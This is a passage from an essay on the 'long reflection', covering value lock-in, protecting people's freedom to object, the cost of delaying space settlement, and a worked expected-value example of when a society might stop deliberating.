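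Such a clause is a small, deliberate lock-in, and the people who write it could choose the wrong thing to protect. A commenter on Dai's essay considers tying the future to the values humanity holds in 2026, then points out that earlier civilisations would have used the same device to keep wives obedient to their husbands. It seems safer to protect people's ability to object than any conclusion they have reached. Christiano makes a similar suggestion when he proposes restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might let people make. Protecting the ability to object isn't neutral either, since someone who believes that criticism of the elders corrupts the young will think it protects the wrong thing. But if she is right, people who are free to object can still discover that. They would have no way to discover that she was wrong if objections were banned.

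Even an open and stable procedure has to produce decisions at some point. On a cosmic scale, waiting loses very little. Christiano roughly estimates that each year of delay in settling space loses a billionth of the future's value, so 10,000 years would lose a hundred-thousandth. This estimate leaves out people who would die in the meantime of diseases that a faster society might have cured.

The risk of a trap probably matters more than the delay. Suppose a society would reach a future worth 60 out of 100 if it stopped reflecting now. Another century of reflection would raise this to 62 but carry a 2% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing. Continuing is worth 0.98 × 62 = 60.8, which is more than 60, so the society should continue. If the century after that would add only one point at the same risk, continuing is worth 0.98 × 63 = 61.7, which is less than 62, so it should stop.

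Nobody could estimate these numbers with any confidence. The estimates would also come from the people whose judgement Dai distrusts, and an overconfident society would conclude that it had little left to learn.

Looking for a single stopping point may be a mistake. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that reflection might continue indefinitely and take up new questions as they arise. People could then stop deliberating at different times for different decisions. Denmark can set a minimum size for pig pens after five meetings, because parliament can change it if the pigs or the farmers do badly. A decision to send out spacecraft that nobody could recall deserves a much longer discussion, and the people who want to launch them shouldn't be the only ones who decide when the discussion ends.
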